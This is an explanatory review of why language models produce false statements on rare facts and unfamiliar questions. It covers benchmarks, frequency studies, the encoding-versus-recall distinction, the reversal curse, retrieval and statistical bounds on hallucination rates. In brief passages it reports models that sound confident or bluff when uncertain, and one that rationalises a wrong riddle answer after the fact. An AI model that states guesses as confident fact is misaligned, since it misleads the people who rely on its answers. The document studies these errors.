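# When and why language models make more errors on unfamiliar questions and in long chains of reasoning

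## What counts as a hallucination, an unfamiliar question and a reasoning step

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a given text with plausible words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Models produce more false statements about people, places and events that few documents mention, and they reason less reliably when a problem differs from those in their training data or takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. Measuring either pattern requires some agreement on what counts as a hallucination, an unfamiliar question and a reasoning step, but researchers use all of these terms in more than one way.

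### How a model learns and how it answers

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pre-training, uses most of the computing power. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can later state without a search engine or a supplied document, is largely a by-product of this prediction task. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models with public data and code, the largest of which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. Roughly 10 trillion tokens in the project's pre-training data were synthetic (written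 by software).

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training gives it that habit. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs, and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards that follow human preferences from rewards for verifiably correct results, as in mathematics or code. Fine-tuning usually comes before RL, but the K2 Team reversed the order for its largest model. It ran RL separately in five domains, one of which combined instruction following with abstention (declining to answer, or writing "I don't know"), then merged the resulting models and fine-tuned last. A wrong answer about an obscure fact can therefore originate in pre-training,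 where the fact rarely appeared, or in post-training, which affects how readily the model answers when it has little relevant information.

A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model generates a birth date it has never encountered by the same procedure, and in the same fluent form, as one that appears on thousands of pages.

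A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Many models are now trained to do this at length. They are known as reasoning models, and the mode is usually called "thinking". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how a model without reasoning and a reasoning model answered the same riddle. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube", then explained each line to fit that answer, including by claiming that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans.

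A reasoning step is one inference, one calculation or one update of a running state, such as adding the next number to a total. Step accuracy is the chance that a model carries out one step correctly, given the state before it. Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A hop is one link between facts in a question that requires several. For example, "When was the director of this film born?" has two hops, from film to director and from director to birth date. Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. Steps are easy to count in a puzzle with fixed moves, but in a free-form chain of thought someone has to decide where each step ends, because one sentence may contain two inferences or none.

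### Hallucinations and reasoning errors

A hallucination is a plausible statement of fact that is false or unsupported, such as an invented birthplace for an obscure painter. A reasoning error is a wrong inference, calculation or state update, whether or not any stated fact is false. If a model has the painter's correct birth and death dates but subtracts them wrongly, it has made a reasoning error, even though the wrong age at death looks exactly like a false statement of fact.

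Whether an answer is false also depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who works on general question answering would not, because it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a prompt says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which contradicts the prompt but is correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test should specify its reference "world", how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Questions about rare facts usually come without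 a document, so their answers are checked against the world itself or a database that stands for it.

Some researchers use the training data as the reference instead. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call an output an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one if it is inconsistent with the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

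Researchers also disagree on whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucination as a special case of error in general, and their mathematical analysis covers misspellings and miscounts as well as false birthdays. One of their examples asks how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, which they classify as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, exclude reasoning errors such as "1+1=3", while Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logically contradictory content. A miscounted letter could therefore count towards the hallucination rate on one benchmark but not on another.

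Liu and colleagues try to narrow the word "hallucination" in another way. They reserve it for cases in which the model has a wrong picture of the world, and exclude those in which it may be uncertain but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. Their formal definition doesn't make this distinction, because it covers any output containing a claim that is false in the reference world. A model can give the same wrong birthday whether it is misremembering or bluffing, and the output alone doesn't show which.

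### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply

In textbook machine learning, training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For a program trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a horse is OOD because the category is new, and a charcoal sketch of a dog is OOD because a familiar category has an unfamiliar look. We can identify both as OOD because we can list the photographs used to train the program.

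For a model that has read much of the web, no such list is practical. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, calls the boundary "ill-defined" under open-world conditions, where concepts blend into one another and nobody can list all the categories. Secrecy makes such a list even harder to compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results. Models with fully public data exist, but according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on one of them, they are increasingly rare and trail models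 for which only the weights are public.

Even public training data would not settle whether a question is unfamiliar. The sum of two particular twelve-digit numbers has probably never appeared in any corpus, but many worked additions have. Whether that sum is unfamiliar depends on whether we compare numbers, lengths or procedures. For large language models, being out-of-distribution (OOD) is best treated as a matter of degree, based on how much a question differs from the training data in content, task, length or format, by some stated measure.

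Lin and colleagues describe a line of research that labels an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when the model misclassifies it. That definition may help an engineer who wants a self-driving car to detect its own failures, but it can't be used to test whether unfamiliarity causes errors, because it makes the answer yes by definition.

### Three stand-ins for unfamiliarity

Since researchers can seldom measure distance from the training data directly, they use substitutes.

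A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the training text. When that text is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, included models with well-documented training data for this reason. For closed models, researchers need a proxy for the count. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Their proxy was the number of published works on each topic, which ranged from millions to fewer than 50. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a general word-frequency score so that models with public and private training data can be compared.

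Researchers can use frequency to test whether accuracy rises with exposure across thousands of facts, even in commercial models, but the result is only a correlation and the proxies for exposure are coarse. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a topic with more papers also contains more distinct facts to learn, so their count mixes repetition with breadth. Name counts can also be a poor measure of how often a particular fact appears, since a footballer's name may occur a hundred thousand times and the footballer's birthplace only ten. *MemoReason* (2026) compares how well models reason over documents before and after real names are replaced with invented ones. For one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the loss of accuracy had no clear relation to how often the original names occurred in its training mix (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). This shows that a name count can fail as a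 predictor even when the training data is open, but because the model was reasoning over supplied text, it isn't evidence against a link between frequency and accuracy when models answer from memory.

A count also doesn't show why a model failed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding (having a fact stored in the weights) and recall (producing it when a question calls for it). Nishida and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about Pelé but may fail when the same question calls him Edson Arantes do Nascimento. In a preliminary test, the model Pythia-12B gave inconsistent results on 23.7% of such question pairs.

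Researchers who train a small model from scratch know what text it has seen. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 25 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 650 million tokens of simple, machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. They fed it text letter by letter so that a typo could not change how the software split a word. Typos were therefore new to the network. As the researchers added them, the network's internal activity spread over more features, which are separate components that a second network extracts from that activity. With a typo in every word, the network used nearly 30% more features. Other groups take the same approach with models trained only on letter transformations.

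This is the only one of the substitutes that lets researchers set the distance themselves and watch the effect, so it provides the best evidence on cause. But the experiment is small. Four of the K2 Team's models were each trained on a 22-trillion-token corpus, which has about 34,000 times as much text as the story model's training data and is far more varied. A weakness in the small model may disappear at that scale, or persist in a form that researchers couldn't predict from the small experiment.

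Researchers create some unfamiliar questions by taking a test that models do well on and changing something that should not affect the answer. Suresh and colleagues put single-letter typos into the questions of MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its chains of thought suggested that it had detected the typo.

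Altering a task works as a test on any model, closed or open, and a large drop in performance is good evidence that success depended on the original form. It does not show that the altered form was absent from the training data. The web is full of typing errors, so a misspelled exam question is not OOD for Llama in the way that a misspelled story was for the small network. An alteration can also make a task harder for anyone. If a typo removes the letter that distinguished two words, for example, part of the drop reflects lost information. The drop is easier to interpret when the altered version is demonstrably no harder in itself.

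### What a hallucination rate counts

Suppose that two models each answer the same 100 factual questions, with the option to abstain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 6 |
| Abstained | 5 | 54 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 45% | 6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% (45 of 50) | 10% (6 of 60) |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 47% (45 of 95) | 13% (6 of 46) |

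On accuracy alone, model A leads 50 to 40. Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user who asks this kind of question will get a falsehood. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly measure how often the model states a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right one. The last row gives the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one.

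These rates can differ widely. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and one abstention gives false answers to 90% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, the same as model A, but its share of false answers across all questions is only a fifth as large. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, calculates its hallucination rate as a share of the questions not answered correctly, and includes partly correct answers among them. In its 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies to the 61% of questions that the model did not get fully right, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Grok 4 had the same accuracy and a rate of 64%, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. Other benchmarks divide by claims instead of questions, as Fan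 and colleagues do for most of their tasks, so a long answer with many easy, true claims lowers the rate.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its answers, about 80% of them are correct. Such a model can still have a hallucination rate of 100% by the AA-Omniscience formula if it answers every question with its best guess and none of its answers are partly correct.

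## Errors on rare facts: missing knowledge and failed recall

A model can get a rare fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it fails to recall it. Early studies of rare facts measured only how often models answered correctly, and many researchers attributed the low scores to missing knowledge. Newer tests that try to separate the two causes suggest that the largest models have stored many of the facts they get wrong, at least when those facts come from Wikipedia.

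### How accuracy rises with frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of open models for documents relevant to each question in two large question sets. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software to match names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

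A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, the number of documents mentioning both names predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either name alone. When fewer than five documents mentioned both names, the single-name counts were unrelated to accuracy.

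It seems unlikely that models are less accurate on rare facts because the questions themselves are harder. Human annotators who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents.

To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did badly, so there was little accuracy to lose. The experiment is good evidence that documents about a fact help a model answer questions about it, but nearly all of that evidence comes from common facts. Some of the drop may also come from shorter training, because the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which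 made it slightly worse in general, and the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a proxy for frequency that is easier to collect, the monthly number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, by filling templates such as "Who was the director of …?" with entries from the database Wikidata. Accuracy rose with page views for nearly all of the 16 types of question, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. On questions about countries, however, accuracy was high regardless of page views, probably because a name often indicates the country. PopQA has no causal test, and page views measure how many people read about a subject, which is only loosely related to how much has been written about it.

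### How far size helps

On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, models of 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% correctly, and the best GPT-3 model answered 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing model size mainly helps models learn popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts did rise steadily with model size, but so slowly that a model would need over 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, millions of times as many as BLOOM, to match human accuracy. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, found that GPT-4's accuracy also fell from popular to moderately popular to obscure subjects. Even for popular subjects, it answered only 48% of their general-knowledge questions correctly.

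Smith and colleagues, who asked models for scholarly references, put size and frequency into one formula. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and on topic, and fitted

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. By the ratio of the two coefficients, a model ten times as large should do about as well on a topic with some 1,600 times fewer works. The fit, to 16 models and 24 topics, explains 60% of the variation in scores. Models of the same size but with different training differed by up to 0.23.

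The gap between topics remains large. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. By the fitted formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic.

The kinds of errors in the wrong references also changed with model size. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the same political science book eight times with different years, and Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on every topic. Larger models more often named a real paper and got its year, journal or co-author wrong. These partly correct references are hard to explain if a model either has a fact or lacks it.

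### Testing storage separately from recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper from Google Research and the Technion, introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

To test encoding, the team gave a model the article's text up to Paterson's name, typically about 100 words. In one version the model had to continue the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question about the missing name. The team counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right in either version. The team kept thinking off throughout this test so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

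To test knowledge, the team removed the passage and asked four questions. Two direct questions ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in conversational wording. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed. By the team's definition, the model knows the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions are right. The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

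Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, about 4.5 million answers in total. For each model, every fact fell into one of five profiles. The second column below describes what a model would do with the Paterson fact if the fact had that profile, and the other columns give the share of all facts in the profile.

| Profile | With the Paterson fact, the model… | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
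|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | can't supply his name in the passage and fails the questions | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | supplies his name, but fails at least one question even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | supplies his name, and passes all four questions only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | supplies his name and passes all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
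| Inference without encoding | can't supply his name, but passes all four questions with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, and GPT-5.2 had encoded 92%. Without thinking, these models had encoded but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all facts (26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5). From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models had encoded far more facts but still could not recall many of them when asked a plain question.

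Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two encoding tasks, with a long and helpful passage, but must pass all four knowledge questions. If it passed each question 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would still fail at least one about a quarter of the time. Counting only the two direct questions narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded. The passage could also help a model guess the answer. The team chose answers that the text should not give away, and frontier models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%. However, a test of outputs can't prove that a fact is in the weights.

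The team excluded answers that only partly matched, made no attempt or could not be verified, which made up under 5% of the total. A model therefore fails a question in WikiProfile when it gives at least as many false answers as true ones, and the profiles provide little information about abstention.

### Which stored facts are hard to recall

The team compared facts from the most viewed fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Several other frontier models had recall gaps of over 25 points but encoding gaps of only a few points. Gemma 3 4B also had a large encoding gap, so the older explanation, that models lack the rare facts,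 still fits small models.

Thinking narrowed the difference between rare and popular facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare ones and 11 for popular ones. Across the reasoning models, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar benefit on ordinary trivia. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, answered 45.2% of questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Trivia questions require no calculation, so the improvement probably comes mostly from better access to stored facts.

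Rewording a question had no detectable effect in WikiProfile, in any of 104 statistical tests. Those conversational rewordings usually keep the names. Nishida and colleagues changed the name itself, and found that models can answer questions about Pelé but fail when he is called Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Models may handle new phrasing as long as the question contains the name under which they learned the fact.

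### The reversal curse

A model can learn that A is B and still fail when a question starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For other facts, which GPT-3 had learned with the name first, the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Extra paraphrases, more data and larger models did not help, but models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

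The same paper includes a test with facts about real people. GPT-4 was asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got 79% of them right, which produced 1,573 child–parent pairs. When given the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded on 33%, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. It correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This test is weaker than the one with invented facts because far more text starts from Tom Cruise than from his mother, so the effect of direction can't be separated from the effect of rarity.

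Models still have some trouble with reversed questions. GPT-5, with thinking turned off, passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the WikiProfile facts that it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. On the multiple-choice versions, though, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The WikiProfile team concludes that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

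The model may instead have stored the fact in one direction only, which could also explain the multiple-choice result. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can check whether that band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, which uses the association in its original order. Thinking could help in the same way, by letting a model write down candidate bands and test each one. It reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. On either account, the answer is in the weights, but the model fails to recall it from the question.

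Experiments on training support the view that models store facts in a particular direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanked-out text, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. They attribute the curse's survival in models trained on trillions of tokens to Zipf's law, by which a few things appear very often and most appear rarely. Text about a famous fact usually covers both orders, but a rare fact may appear in only one, so the reversal curse is partly a problem of rare facts.

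### Facts that barely appear anywhere

WikiProfile can't show that frontier models have stored nearly everything, because the team chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. This choice let the team measure encoding even in small models. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and other websites copy it, so even the text of a page in the least viewed fifth may have appeared many times in training. Kalai and colleagues mathematically analyse facts that appear only once in the training text, which are probably much rarer than most facts in WikiProfile.

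Li (2026) tested rarer facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort 1,400 questions into seven tiers of difficulty. The last tier contains questions that even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, got wrong. Many ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Frontier models answered about 22 to 28% of the questions in this tier correctly, partly through lucky guesses. On average, the 140 models tested correctly identified 7% of computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with 10,000 or more.

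Thinking helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the last. We would expect this pattern if thinking mainly recovers stored facts, as the WikiProfile results suggest, and most facts in the last tier were missing from the weights. The evidence is indirect because Li did not test whether the models had encoded the facts. Refusals also scored the same as wrong answers, and thinking made some models refuse more often. Accuracy in the last tier is low partly because Li filled it with questions that a leading model had failed.

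Another of Li's results suggests that storage is limited. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points of accuracy. Models released in 2026 did no better than models of the same size from 2023, although small and large models alike are compared here at fixed size, and at fixed size scores on reasoning tests rose quickly over that period. Better training methods seem to have helped small models reason without letting them store many more rare facts. Ma and Hewitt's results are consistent with this. They used RL to train GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts, and its accuracy on trivia rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, possibly because a model of that size stores few of the answers.

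*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence that models handle rare facts well than it first appears, because its selection method would exclude most facts that barely appear anywhere. The researchers looked for facts on which sources disagree, in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 failed outright on only 2 to 3% of the 1,094 questions, but thinking was on and either answer was enough to avoid a failure. The models gave both answers on only about half of the questions, and the researchers found that they did so more often when more documents supported the less common answer.

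Famous subjects have rare facts too. For institutions and places with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study got the name right 73% of the time but the year of founding or opening only 47% of the time. For the most obscure subjects, the two rates were almost the same, at 30% and 26%.

### New facts and other languages

A model can't have encoded an event that happened after its training data ends. Thinking longer or rewording the question can help with a failure to recall, but it can't supply a fact the model never encoded, although the model may still guess correctly. It is less clear whether a model has encoded events from the last months before the cutoff, because little may have been written about them by then. WikiProfile mostly avoids this problem because its questions must have answers that don't change over time, but it does include some recent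 events. When asked which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro dated the loan to December 2022 and declined to answer.

Li gives an informal example of how a fact comes to be stored in a model's weights. For three years, Li and a few colleagues asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest. The models came from different companies, so differences in size and training data may explain the improvement as much as the passage of time does.

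The challenge names were in Chinese, which raises the question of whether a model trained on a fact in one language can use it in another. If recall depends on how closely a question resembles the original text, changing the language should make recall harder, especially when names are written in a different script. The best test would be to ask the same model the same question in both languages, which the main frequency studies did not do. Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents, even for the multilingual BLOOM, and Smith and colleagues asked questions only in English.

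Li found that models answered more accurately about subjects with articles in more language editions of Wikipedia. But for 78 questions where Li also had English page views, the number of editions did not help predict accuracy once those views were taken into account. Coverage in other languages apparently did little to improve these answers, though the number of editions is a crude measure of how much text exists. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists temporal and cultural knowledge among the areas where researchers still do not understand persistent failures well.

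### What retrieval repairs

A system can also search for documents and put them in the prompt, which is called retrieval. This helps whether a fact is missing from the weights or just hard to recall. It also removes the reversal problem, since models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts. Models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do, which is the opposite of the models' usual pattern. With an ordinary keyword search instead, accuracy still improved at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding documents about them.

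Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the single best paragraph that their search system found for each PopQA question, and showed that how well the model answered depended heavily on what the search found.

| GPT-3 on PopQA | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong alone, right with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right alone, wrong with retrieval | 10% | 14% |
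| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and made another 10% wrong, a net gain of 7 points. In nearly all the cases where a right answer became wrong, the retrieved paragraph did not contain the right answer. The same was true of most of the errors that remained. Retrieval introduced errors more often on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could often answer correctly without retrieval. The researchers therefore used retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold. For the rest, GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph before answering. This raised accuracy to 46.5%, about 5 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike.

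These experiments used old models and at most three paragraphs from Wikipedia, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems, which can search the web repeatedly, will find the right page. For the rarest topics, Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval over larger models, though they did not test retrieval. Retrieval can help only if someone has published the fact somewhere the search covers and the model uses what it finds. Fan and colleagues still found many hallucinations in HALLUHARD when models could search the web.

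## Why learning from text produces errors on facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the four authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They argue on statistical grounds that, for some kinds of fact, a model that has learned to imitate text well must generate falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if its memory is perfect and its training text contains no mistakes.

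The argument is about arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to anything else the model has read. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, because it can learn the rule from other numbers. But it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it has read. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which began this line of work, gives the example of a sentence about what someone named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Such sentences are easy to make up, and nearly all made-up ones are false.

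### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 50 famous people, and the other 200 are about 200 people mentioned once each. How likely is the next statement from the same source to be about someone new?

Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of statements about people who appear exactly once in the sample to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. Here that share is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The estimate works because if we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is about someone the other 999 don't mention. The estimate's likely error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements.

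Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and Kalai and colleagues call it the singleton rate. It is a share of statements, not of people, so in the example it is 20%, even though 200 of the 250 people (80%) appear only once.

A model that memorised all 1,000 statements and generated new ones in the same proportions as the source would make about 20% of its statements about people it had never read about. It would have no information about their birthdays, so it would get about one date in 365 right, and nearly 20% of everything it generated about birthdays would be false. None of these errors would involve the 200 people who appeared once, because the model would remember their birthdays. The number of such people only helps to estimate how much of the source the model hasn't seen.

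Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a lower bound on the share of generated statements that are false. It holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

For lunches, there are so many possible falsehoods for each fact that the third term is almost zero. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 82%, and the formula guarantees nothing. The later bound by Kalai and colleagues works for birthdays. It also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know", which the 2023 version left out.

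### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. They imagine a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the training source and half are wrong ones picked at random. Tossing a coin to classify them would give an error rate of 50%.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. For birthdays, the rule is to accept a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 and to reject it otherwise. Mistakes on the test then imply mistakes in writing:

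- If the rule accepts a wrong date, the model writes that date with a probability above 1/364 when someone asks about that person. The date makes up a smaller part of the test, because 364 wrong dates share only half of it. Wrongly accepted dates therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.
- If the rule rejects a right date, the model gives that date a probability of at most 1/364. But a well-calibrated model generates rejected answers about as often, in total, as the training source does. Right dates can account for very little of that probability, so nearly all of it must go to wrong ones. The factor of two appears again because right answers fill only half the test.

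Together these give the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all the model's responses, including abstentions. The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model and the training source generate answers that the rule accepts.

If the misclassification rate is 10% and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.3%, or about 19.7%, minus the calibration gap. A gap of 5 points would lower this minimum to about 14.7%. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, there are two valid answers for every 364 wrong ones, and the minimum before subtracting the gap is about 19.5%.

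A singleton rate of 20% indicates that about 20% of the source's answers concern people the model has never read about. On the part of the test about these people, any rule will be wrong half the time on average. Accepting every date misclassifies the incorrect half, and rejecting every date does no better. The overall misclassification rate is therefore at least about 10%, even if the model judges every familiar birthday correctly. Doubling this gives the same 20%.

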